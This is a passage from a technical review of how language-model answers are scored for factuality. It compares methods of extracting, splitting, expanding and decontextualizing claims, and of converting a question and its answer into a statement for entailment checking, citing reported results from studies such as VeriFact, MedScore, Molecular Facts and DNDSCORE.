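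Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, examined what SAFE misses. Four annotators read 451 claims from answers to 14 questions and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition. For example, one claim was that the price of gold could drop by 20–50%, but in the answer this depended on demand for gold jewellery disappearing. Another 38% of the incomplete claims were ambiguous. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 relations of time, cause or condition per response. For example, an extractor might split a sentence from Tran and colleagues, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline", into two claims. The grader could then confirm both events without checking that one caused the other.

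VeriFact, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds a repair step to SAFE. Three language models look for incomplete and missing claims, and any problem that one of them reports goes back to a model for correction. The test used responses on which SAFE often had these problems:

| Method | Incomplete claims | Missing facts per response | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
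| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

The first two measures favour VeriFact because GPT-4o scored them with the same prompt that VeriFact uses to find problems. The last measure is more independent because annotators wrote the facts, and VeriFact still scores almost ten percentage points higher than SAFE on it.

When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of those claims. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted. Adding true context does not always help an answer pass, because an incomplete claim can be easier to support than the full one. In those cases, completing the claim removes a false positive.

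In medicine, the choice of extraction method can matter more than the quality of the answer. For *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) took 300 replies by doctors on Reddit, had a model rewrite them as chatbot responses, and extracted claims in several ways. MedScore's own prompt includes medical examples and tells the model to keep conditions such as "if the pain gets worse".

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
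|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Responses with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Valid claims in three hand-checked responses | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |
| Factuality score, GPT-4o judging from memory | 32.0% | 70.5% | 81.9% |
| Factuality score against medical texts | 45.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

The same judge gives the same responses 32% when FActScore extracts the claims and 82% when VeriScore does. FActScore's result reflects claims that no medical source could confirm, such as "I spoke to your doctor". VeriScore's is based on very few claims, and Huang and colleagues excluded responses with no extracted claims from the average, so a response whose content VeriScore missed entirely has no effect on its score.

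The problem was worse with answers that ordinary people had written on Yahoo, where VeriScore found no claims in 53.7%. One reply to a question about losing weight quickly advised against starvation and laxatives and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. VeriScore extracted no claims from this reply, while MedScore extracted three, including "Quick weight loss is not healthy."

To make such omissions visible, Huang and colleagues scored each answer by the share of its extracted claims that came from passages people had marked as verifiable. They gave −1 to any answer that had such passages but yielded no claims. This penalty lowered VeriScore's average from 82.2% to 47.5%, but MedScore's only from 65.1% to 63.4%. Evaluators who report a factuality score should at least also report the share of answers that yielded no claims.

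### How finely to split

An atomic claim asserts one thing, but what counts as one thing is not obvious. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits naturally into one claim per state, but an extractor could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Because they see no clear place to stop, they do not score extraction methods on atomicity. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

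Trivial claims can inflate a score. Suppose an answer says that California and New York both have a ban, but only California does. Splitting the answer into one claim per state gives a score of 50%. Adding "California exists" and "New York exists" raises the score to 75%, although the answer is no better.

Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checker repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it when the evidence supported only some of those parts. Finer splitting would prevent these false positives.

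Hu, Long and Wang (2024) measured the trade-off between these drawbacks in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They checked texts whole and after splitting them with each of three methods. The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of "supported" verdicts that are right with the share of supported texts that the checker labels "supported". AlignScore is the weakest of the three checkers and GPT-4o-mini the strongest.

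| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 40.8 | 38.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 72.3 | 65.2 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 48.1 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 54.3 |

Splitting mostly helped AlignScore and hurt GPT-4o-mini. MiniCheck did worse on short claims. On longer responses, its F1 rose by almost 20 points, but its balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 56.8% to 56.3% with FActScore's splitting. This means that MiniCheck accepted more texts, both supported and unsupported, without getting better at telling them apart.

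Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k₀ for the whole text and k₁ for its pieces. Let e be the chance that the search for evidence on the whole text goes wrong, and E the combined error from splitting the text and searching for every piece. Then

**gain from splitting = A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e)**

Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A weak checker that is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on pieces gains 11 points. A strong checker that is right 90% of the time on whole texts and 93% on pieces loses about 6, because it was already accurate on whole texts. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, so the formula explains the direction of their results but cannot predict their size.

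They tested the idea further on 3,000 texts, each made of one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat. GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single-sentence texts, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences.

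In other comparisons, too, splitting claims did not reliably improve results. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker, found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. When Huang split claims with the model trained in *DecMetrics*, all seven checkers tested did slightly or clearly worse than on whole claims. Both papers accepted a text only if every piece passed. Under that rule, a checker that accepts each true piece 95% of the time would accept a true text of four pieces only 81% of the time, if its errors are independent.

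More recent work has studied when splitting helps. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found gains only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Giving every piece the evidence for the whole claim could make results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the best level of detail depends on the checker, and trained a small model to choose it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

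Evaluators can repair some of the damage from splitting by reviewing the claims. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in FActScore's claims and revise them, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score on ChatGPT responses rose from 54.3 to 70.6, close to the 71.6 for unsplit text. Tran and colleagues recommend revising only claims that fail a check, because their language model made the splitting worse in about 4% of revisions. The check also has to look at each claim separately. In their example, a sentence about Einstein yields "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". A check that only looks for Einstein's name somewhere among the claims would pass this one, even though it doesn't name him, because another claim does.

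### Answers of a single phrase

In a long answer, it is hard to find all the claims and divide them sensibly. A one-word answer such as "Paris" has nothing to divide, and selection can only do harm, because a model given only the word has no statement to verify. Claimify shows the model the question, but Metropolitansky and Larson tested it only on long answers. Claimify also joins any sentence of fewer than five characters to the next one, which usefully keeps a reply such as "No." with its explanation.

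Huang and colleagues count a Yahoo answer consisting of the word "powder" among those with nothing to verify. Whether that is right depends on the question, since "powder" would be a complete and checkable answer to "What form does this medicine come in?"

The extraction prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) handles such cases explicitly. It tells the model to turn a very short answer into a complete statement using context from the question, and always to return at least one fact. These instructions work for "Paris", but they also force the model to produce a fact from "Quite some time ago" or "I don't know".

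Forced splitting is another risk. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that using six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into vague fragments, whereas splitting a claim into as many facts as it contains does not. Quality measures designed for long texts can also encourage unnecessary splitting. DecMetrics rewards high entropy across groups of overlapping claims, so a single claim always scores zero, even when one claim is the correct result.

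For most one-phrase answers, an evaluator can therefore skip selection and splitting and just complete the phrase. Lists are the exception, because splitting them allows partial credit. If a question asks for three names and the answer gets one wrong, splitting gives it two thirds of the credit instead of none. Splitting does not help when the question asks for a count and the answer lists names instead, because none of the resulting claims contains the number.

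## Completing a claim with the words of the question

Da and colleagues use a small language model, Llama-3-8B, both to extract the claims in an answer and to complete them with words from the question.

### The procedure

Let q be the question and r one sampled answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Llama-3 extracts the claims c₁, …, cₖ from r.
2. The Extender, which is Llama-3 with a different prompt, completes each claim: **c′ⱼ = Extender(cⱼ, q)**.
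3. A program joins the completed claims into one text: **r′ = c′₁ ⊕ c′₂ ⊕ … ⊕ c′ₖ**, where ⊕ means putting one text after another.

The program does this for every sampled answer, and the uncertainty measure then compares the expanded answers instead of the raw ones.

Under the extraction prompt, the model must extract every claim in the text, replace pronouns with what they refer to, and keep each claim under 15 words. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, three sentences about the tennis player Tomas Berdych become seven claims that partly repeat each other. One claim gives the score of a match, and the next gives the same score and adds the day. If a long answer yields claims like these, the joined text will be repetitive.

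The extraction prompt requires a self-contained claim but does not include the question. Given only "These three", the model cannot determine whom "these" refers to, so it can return the phrase unchanged or make something up.

The Extender receives the question along with one claim. Its prompt tells it to complete the sentence if a part is missing and to replace any remaining pronouns. The prompt doesn't tell it to preserve the claim's meaning or to leave errors uncorrected. A stricter prompt in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) has a model turn every option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, including the incorrect ones. It tells the model to keep as much of the original text as possible and to rephrase only for grammar. An evaluator could add the same rules to the Extender's prompt.

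Da and colleagues leave "low-quality" answers unchanged so that the original errors remain in the evaluation. They find these answers with regular expressions (patterns that match strings of characters) but do not define "low-quality" or list the patterns. Regular expressions can detect an empty reply or a row of symbols, but they cannot determine that "Four" is wrong and "Three" is right. Most wrong answers therefore go through the Extender, and the errors remain only if it copies them unchanged. Nothing would lead it to change "Four" if it has never had access to the story, but it is more likely to change "Madrid" when the question asks for the capital of France.

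The procedure also adds many model calls. With 20 sampled answers of one claim each, a question needs 20 extractions and 20 expansions. The 7,983 CoQA questions that Da and colleagues use would therefore require about 320,000 calls.

### From "These three" to a full sentence

CoQA is a set of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage and another answers them. Da and colleagues show what the Extender did with Llama-2-13B's answers to the CoQA question "How many students became heroes?", whose reference answer is "Three". The second column below shows the words that the Extender could copy from the question, and the third shows those it had to infer.

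| Raw answer | Added from the question | Inferred or guessed | Expanded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These three" | "students became heroes" | Nothing | "Three students became heroes" |
| "Three high students" | "became heroes" | "school" | "Three high school students became heroes" |
| "Andrew Willis, Chris Willis, Reece Galea" | "students", "became heroes" | "Three" | "Three students: Andrew Willis, Chris Willis and, Reece Galea became heroes" |
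| "Andrew and his two friends went to help Nicholle Price" | "became heroes" | That they succeeded in helping | "Andrew and his two friends helped Nicholle Price and became heroes" |

The first expansion is the only one that just completes the phrase. It does drop "these", which referred to particular people, but the question did not ask who they were.

In the second example, "school" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Extender's guess is probably right, since "high students" makes little sense here, but adding the word corrects a mistake by the model under test. This is harmless if the evaluation measures only whether the number is right, but a grader that checks every detail would credit the model for a word the Extender added.

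The third matters most because the question asks for the number. The model named three people, and the Extender counted them. The count is correct, but the answer didn't indicate that the list was complete, so the Extender turned a possibly partial answer into a full one. If the model had named only two of the students, counting them would have produced a definite wrong answer.

In the fourth, "went to help" has become the stronger claim "helped". The Extender did not count the people this time, although Andrew and two friends also make three. So two answers that imply the same number are expanded differently, and a strict grader might accept one and reject the other. The expanded sentence also doesn't call them students, so it does not strictly entail "Three students became heroes".

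Expansion still made the answers easier to match. Da and colleagues report that the NLI model's entailment probabilities rose for the two answers beginning "These three" and "Three high".

None of the expanded sentences identifies the event, because the Extender receives neither the passage nor the earlier questions. The problem would be worse later in a conversation. If the next question were "How old were they?" and the answer "Seventeen", the Extender could only produce "They were seventeen." The missing context does little harm when a program compares samples for the same question, because all of them lack it. But a fact-checker searching for evidence could find many stories in which three students became heroes, and the sentence wouldn't show which one was meant.

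Giving the Extender the passage would solve this problem, but the passage also contains the right answer, which the Extender could use to correct or fill in what the model said. It is safer to provide only the earlier questions and answers, or to have a separate step first rewrite the question so that it makes sense on its own.

### Turning a question and answer into a statement

Researchers were combining questions and answers into statements years before Da and colleagues, originally to produce training data for NLI models. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) combine a question such as "Who called Taylor?" with an answer, "Liz", to get "Liz called Taylor". Each question comes with a passage, which should entail the statement if the answer is correct but not if it is wrong. They made more than 500,000 NLI examples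 this way from five question sets.

They first wrote rules for the conversion. To combine "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's" into a statement, a program has to recognize that "where" belongs with "go" and not "buy", change "does go" to "goes", and insert "to" before the shop's name. The rules often produced the wrong preposition, as in "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958".

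Next, Demszky and colleagues paid people to write statements or correct the program's drafts, withholding the passage so that the writers could not add facts from it. They then trained a neural network on the resulting statements. The network's output exactly matched a human-written statement in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the question set. Many of the other outputs were also acceptable, since a statement can have several good wordings, but some changed the meaning. For example, the network turned a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall into a statement that he "shot into the wall".

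They also tested whether wrong answers produce unsupported statements. People rated 1,000 statements made from correct answers to questions about films and 1,000 made from incorrect ones. Given the plot summary, the raters judged more than 90% of the statements from correct answers more likely true than false, and about 80% of those from incorrect answers not likely to be true. Some statements built from wrong answers therefore look plausible to people who read the evidence, even before an NLI model makes any mistakes.

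A current language model can do the conversion without special training. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) gave GPT-3.5 two examples and found that its statements matched human-written ones about as closely as a trained model's did. Repeated runs produced identical statements about 85% of the time, and the differences had almost no effect on the final grades.

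To build *CoverBench*, a test of fact-checkers, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) also used prompted models to turn questions and answers into statements. The example in their prompt keeps the rounding, which a shorter statement might drop: "The population of Europe, rounded to the nearest million, is 741,000,000." They checked every statement by hand and rewrote the incorrect ones. Da and colleagues do not report a similar check of the Extender's output.

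### Checking converted answers against a passage

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used conversion to grade answers that a question-answering system had copied from a passage. They trained T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on the statements collected by Demszky and colleagues, so that it could turn a question and its answer into a statement. A second model decontextualized the sentence that contained the answer, rewriting it to make sense without the rest of the passage. An NLI model then compared the two complete sentences to decide whether the passage supported the answer.

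A good converter preserves errors in the proposed answer so that a grader can reject them. For example, one question was "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", and the proposed answer was Venkaiah Naidu. The old rules garbled the sentence by replacing "who" with the name. The new converter correctly put the name at the end. The resulting statement is false, because India's first vice president was Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan.

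With both rewriting steps, an NLI model trained without question-answering data accepted 82.5% of the reference answers in SQuAD 2.0. The dataset also includes questions that the passage cannot answer, so any answer to them should be rejected. The NLI model rejected 78.5% of the answers that the system gave to these questions.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether conversion was necessary by giving the NLI model either the converted statement or the original question with the answer appended. They ranked the answers by entailment probability and measured the F1 score as the system answered a growing share of the questions. Conversion gave better results across the five question sets, as did decontextualizing the passage sentence instead of using it as written. On two of the sets, the full passage worked even better than the decontextualized sentence.

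This comparison used an NLI model trained only on ordinary sentence pairs, not on questions followed by answers. Training on 191,000 examples converted from real questions improved the model considerably. When combined with the question-answering system's confidence, the best version raised F1 from 81.6 to 87.1 on the 20% of questions where confidence was highest.

To find out why this improved grader still failed, the researchers examined 300 of its errors, 100 each from Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google), TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0. Each cell lists false positives, then false negatives.

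| Cause | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question conversion | 3 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 2 |
| Decontextualization | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 11 |
| NLI model misjudged the pair | 12 / 39 | 2 / 14 | 12 / 56 | 26 / 109 |
| Passage does not support the right answer | 0 / 23 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 67 |
| Support is elsewhere in the passage | 0 / 11 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 31 |
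| Answer overlaps the reference and is acceptable | 3 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Reference is wrong or incomplete | 5 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 26 / 0 |
| **Total** | **23 / 77** | **26 / 74** | **31 / 69** | **80 / 220** |

Conversion caused 7 of the 300 errors, but 5 of these were false positives. The last two causes account for 49 of the 80 false positives, and in most of those cases the grader was probably right to accept the answer. Conversion caused about one in six of the remaining 31, which are clear false positives. These numbers are small and are shares of the errors rather than error rates, but they suggest that a bad conversion is more likely to make the grader accept a wrong answer than reject a right one.

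Many of the false negatives are also debatable. For 67 of them, the answer was right but the passage did not establish it. One passage mentioned a paper by John von Neumann on an early computer without saying that he developed the central processing unit. Chen and colleagues argue that the grader should reject such answers.

One conversion error began with the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" The system answered "Mike Pence", which is not an age. The converter then wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true while Pence held the office but dropped "how old" and so answered a different question. Any fact-checker with good evidence would accept that sentence, and a better fact-checker would accept it more reliably. A grader that compared the sentence with a reference giving his age could still reject it.

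In another case, a long question said that Theodore Roosevelt had formed the Progressive Party and then asked for the party's other name. The converter copied the first part and left out the answer, so the resulting statement is true whatever the system answered.

*Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) describes a simple repair for the second kind of error. If fewer than half of the answer's words appear in the statement, a program adds the answer to the end. Forcing the converter to include the answer had often produced nonsense. The repair would not help with Mike Pence, because both words of his name are already in the statement. An evaluator would also have to check that the statement gives the kind of information the question asked for, here an age.

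### Yes and no

"Yes" and "no" answers seem ideal for expansion because they depend entirely on the question. However, the extraction prompt of Da and colleagues does not include the question, which leaves no claim to extract from a bare "No". Older converters also had trouble with such answers because Demszky and colleagues had removed yes/no questions from their main training data. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) later combined the original 61,000 training pairs with about 6,000 yes/no pairs, and *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) used a set of yes/no questions and a set of science questions.

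Real answers often contain more than one word. Mo, Fetahu and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements*, give three replies to "Did Sandy want coffee?" The first is yes, but only if there is cake. The second is no, Sandy wants tea. The third, "She'd rather have water", means no without using the word. An extender that reduces the first reply to "Sandy wants coffee" drops the condition, and the resulting sentence may be false.

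Mo and colleagues had experts rewrite 1,500 answers from Amazon's product pages, trained several models on part of this set, and judged 50 rewrites by each model. Their two best systems kept the condition in 80% of the answers that had one, compared with 70% for an ordinary T5 model. All three preserved the yes or no in 95–97% of cases, but only about three quarters of their rewrites meant the same as the expert's version. These figures are rough, since the two annotators agreed only 52% of the time on whether the meaning was the same. The models are also much weaker than current ones.

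Expanding "no" into a full statement can also reveal whether the statement is true. Jacovi and colleagues found that in one set of converted medical questions, statements containing a negation were more often false, so a fact-checker could use the negation to guess the answer without reading the evidence. The researchers removed this effect by selecting examples that models got wrong when shown only the statement.

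An evaluator can avoid negated statements by turning only the yes/no question into a statement and recording the answer separately. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) has a one-line prompt for this conversion. "Did Sandy want coffee?" would become "Sandy wanted coffee", and the answer "no" would count as correct if the evidence contradicts that statement. This works for plain yes or no answers, but a conditional answer still needs its own sentence.

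### Rewriting the answer or showing the question

The simplest alternative to an extender is to put the question in front of the unchanged answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) do this in *Semantic Uncertainty* when they group sampled answers. Their NLI model compares, for example, "What is the capital of France? Paris" with "What is the capital of France? It's Paris". They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the method judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, the source of the heroes question.

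This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that conversion works better than attaching the answer to the question. The results probably differ because the studies compared different things. Kuhn and colleagues put the same question before both texts, so both had the same unusual format. Chen and colleagues compared a question and answer with an ordinary sentence from a passage, so only one text had that format. Neither study tested both methods on both kinds of comparison.

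The result on CoQA also casts doubt on how much the Extender adds. Da and colleagues describe entailment between answers "given the context of question Q", but their equation passes only the two answers to the NLI model. If their raw answers lacked the question, part of any gain from expansion may come just from supplying it. A fair test would compare expanded answers with raw answers preceded by the question.

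The effect of expansion also depends on the rule for grouping answers. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if entailment is the most probable label in both directions. Lin and colleagues require only that entailment be more probable than contradiction, so a pair with probabilities of 6% for entailment, 4% for contradiction and 90% for neither would pass in that direction. A fragment can therefore match a full sentence even when the NLI model gives "neither" most of the probability, which leaves fewer missed agreements for expansion to correct.

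Yao and Barbosa provide the best evidence on graders that compare an answer with a reference. They had GPT-3.5 convert the answer and the reference into statements, then test whether either statement entailed the other. If so, they accepted the answer. The table shows how often each grader agreed with human verdicts on answers to Natural Questions. The "small models" version used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to write the statements and a separate NLI model to test entailment.

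| System that answered | Word matching | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-3.5 judge, best of four other prompts | Converted statements, GPT-3.5 | Converted statements, small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-FiD | 89.7% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| InstructGPT | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| ChatGPT | 80.3% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 85.0% |
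| BingChat | 82.3% | 69.5% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 82.0% |

Conversion followed by an entailment test beat the ordinary GPT-3.5 judge for every system except DPR-FiD. This exception matters because DPR-FiD copies short phrases from documents, and expansion is supposed to help with such answers. The gains came from systems that can reply in full sentences, especially BingChat. Conversion may help in grading these systems by reducing a long reply to the part that answers the question.

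The comparison also changes two things at once, because the method both rewrites the answers and replaces the judge's instructions with an entailment test. The lenient acceptance rule is not the main reason for the gain. When Yao and Barbosa rejected answers that were merely more general than the reference, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for each system. But they did not run the entailment test on the original answers, and they report accuracy and F1 scores without separating false positives from false negatives.

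The small-model version is closest to the setup of Da and colleagues, who pair an 8-billion-parameter extender with an NLI model. This version beat simple word matching for three of the five systems and did slightly worse for the other two. Human annotators agreed with each other more than 95% of the time, so all the graders had room to improve.

The choice of method therefore depends on the grader. A language-model judge that sees the question needs only the original answer. When an NLI model compares samples, putting the question before each one is a good first choice, and rewriting is worthwhile only if it does better on human-labelled pairs.

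Rewriting is more useful when an NLI model checks an answer against a passage, because it makes the answer an ordinary sentence like those in the passage. Rewriting is also hard to avoid when a program searches for evidence on each claim separately. In both cases the evaluator should keep the raw answer next to the expanded one, because the Extender does not mark the words it adds, whereas Claimify puts them in brackets.

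Neither method is safe for graders that count shared words. "Rome" and "Paris" share no words, so their F1 score is zero. "The capital of France is Rome" and "The capital of France is Paris" share five of their six words, so their score is 0.83, well above the threshold of 0.5 that Farquhar and colleagues used for short answers. Putting the question in front of both names has the same effect.

Word-counting metrics work better if a program shortens both texts instead. Jacovi and colleagues use a prompt to extract only the term that answers the question, but shortening can also hide errors. In the prompt's example, a model is asked how much stocks rose in 2001 and replies, "The stocks in 2005 rose $50 from 2001." The prompt reduces this to "$50", which no longer shows that the reply was about a different period.

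## How much context to add when claims are fact-checked

When a program searches for evidence on each claim, the claim has to identify the right person or event. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that contains the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Replacing "She" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because another athlete has the same name. A fact-checker could find a page about that athlete and accept a claim that is false of the footballer.

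Too much context causes the opposite error. Suppose the extender adds Jansson's date of birth to the true claim that she played for the club Hammarby IF. A club history that lists her as a player but gives no birth dates does not support the whole expanded claim, so a strict fact-checker rejects the claim.

### Decontextuality and minimality

Gunjal and Durrett set two requirements for an expanded claim. The first, decontextuality, is that the claim must mean the same thing on its own as the original did in context. This is Choi and colleagues' definition, but meeting it here takes more detail because the claim has to identify one specific person, place or event. For example, "George Town" needs a country, since the Cayman Islands and Malaysia each have one.

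The second requirement, minimality, decides between wordings that meet the first. If M is the set of those wordings and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support wording m, then

**best wording = the m in M for which E(m) contains the most documents**

By this standard, "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, the former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will confirm the first description. Gunjal and Durrett call a claim that meets both requirements a molecular fact. Metropolitansky and Larson set a looser standard, under which missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict.

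Nobody can count every supporting document, so the method that Gunjal and Durrett propose only approximates minimality. It uses two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo:

1. The model identifies the claim's main subject and lists, from its own knowledge, others with the same name. It then names the kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, year of birth or location. If it knows of only one, it answers "None".
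2. The model receives the claim, the subject, the chosen kind of detail and the whole response. It finds the detail in the response and adds as little as possible.

For the claim about the medal, the first stage should return "Ann Jansson" and "profession". The second stage should find the profession in the text and write "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". A page about the other athlete does not support this claim.

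The second stage takes its detail from the response, which limits what the model can invent. The first stage is less reliable, because a model that has information about only one Ann Jansson will not identify the name as ambiguous. The method also assumes that each claim contains at most one ambiguous name.

### Details that make a true claim fail

To estimate how often added details could cause wrong rejections, Gunjal and Durrett expanded 812 claims from ChatGPT responses. They used a simple prompt that asks for missing context and the revision prompt from SAFE, which mainly replaces pronouns and other vague references. They did not include their own two-stage method in this experiment, which had three steps:

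1. An entailment model selected the expanded claims that asserted the original fact and at least one other fact from the same response. For example, "The album was released in 2018" had become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", which also says that the album is a compilation.
2. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an article that supported the other facts in the response but not the added one.
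3. A checker compared the article with both versions of the claim. If it accepted the original and rejected the expanded version, the addition had probably caused the rejection.

The authors then judged whether each of these additions was necessary.

| | SAFE's prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that reached the third step | 8.5% | 23.4% |
| Claims rejected only after expansion | 3.9% | 13.4% |
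| Share of those rejected claims with a needless addition | 43.8% | 72.5% |
| **Share of all claims with a needless, harmful addition** | **1.7%** | **9.6%** |

Many of the other additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US", even though a document that doesn't mention the country will not support the expanded claim.

The last row shows how many claims are vulnerable, not how many would fail in practice, because the added details were deliberately left out of the articles. But even small rates matter in long answers. If each claim had an independent 1.7% chance of a harmful addition, 23% of 15-claim responses would contain at least one, and at 9.6%, 78% would.

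### Testing expansion on people who share a name

The second experiment used 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name, such as the swimmer and the footballer both called Dick Hanley. The checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of the people with that name. Gunjal and Durrett counted a verdict as accurate only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

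| | Not expanded | SAFE's prompt | Simple prompt | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per claim | 7.6 | 9.9 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| **Accuracy** | **68.7%** | **73.4%** | **76.2%** | **74.7%** |
| Correct claim matched several people's pages | 16.2% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Correct claim matched only the wrong person's page | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Correct claim matched no page | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
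| Wrong claim accepted | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 9.8% |

The last four rows show errors as shares of all claims. Most of the improvement comes from correct claims that no longer match several people's pages. An ordinary fact-checker that accepts a claim if any page supports it would have accepted those claims anyway. For such a fact-checker, only the last two rows count as errors. Expansion would give its verdicts better evidence but make almost no difference to its accuracy, which would be 85.8% without expansion and between 85.4% and 86.3% with it.

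With the two-stage method, the checker accepted fewer wrong claims but rejected more correct ones. Without expansion, it accepted 78% of wrong claims and rejected 2% of correct ones. With the two-stage method, it accepted 61% of wrong claims and rejected 6% of correct ones. These changes cancel out in overall accuracy only because most of the claims were correct. The reported figures imply that about 16% were wrong. If half were wrong, the two-stage method would raise accuracy from about 60% to 67%.

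Gunjal and Durrett also read 25 expanded claims from each method. SAFE's prompt added no unnecessary details but left 76% of the claims ambiguous. The simple prompt added unnecessary details to 56%. The two-stage method got 52% right; half of the rest had unnecessary details and half were still ambiguous. With so few claims, these figures are rough.

The hardest claims were at the point where a biography of one person began to use facts about someone else with the same name. In a test with GPT-3.5, every method became less accurate there, and both simpler prompts did worse than no expansion. The two-stage method did somewhat better than the simpler prompts, but much worse than a prompt that included the correct identities from Wikipedia.

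### Splitting first or expanding first

An extender can add context to a whole sentence before a program splits it into claims, or to each claim afterwards. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) shows how the order affects the score with an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino. The biography correctly calls him an American filmmaker but later says "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema".

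| Order | Resulting claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then expand | The same three claims with his name, each now mentioning the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Expand, then split | The original three claims with his name, plus "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" | 3 of 4 |

Adding context after splitting the sentence into claims puts the wrong decade in all three, so one mistake counts three times. Adding context before splitting puts his nationality and profession in the sentence, and the splitter turns them into an extra claim. That claim is true, but it repeats information already in the biography.

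Wanner and colleagues tested both orders on biographies by 12 language models. They also tested a joint method, in which a single prompt has GPT-4o mini write each short claim alongside its expanded version. The two-step methods used the expansion prompt from *Molecular Facts*.

They graded the claims using FActScore with a small, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The grader receives the person's name, text from that person's Wikipedia page and one claim, and must answer "True" or "False".

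| Claims graded | Claims per biography | Score | Score without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| Split, then expanded | 43.5 | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| Expanded, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Joint method, short claims | 36.0 | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Joint method, expanded claims | 36.0 | 47.7% | 45.7% |

Expansion thus raises the score by 12 or 13 percentage points, whichever order is used. On a second dataset, LFQA (long answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"), it raises the score by 3 to 8 points.

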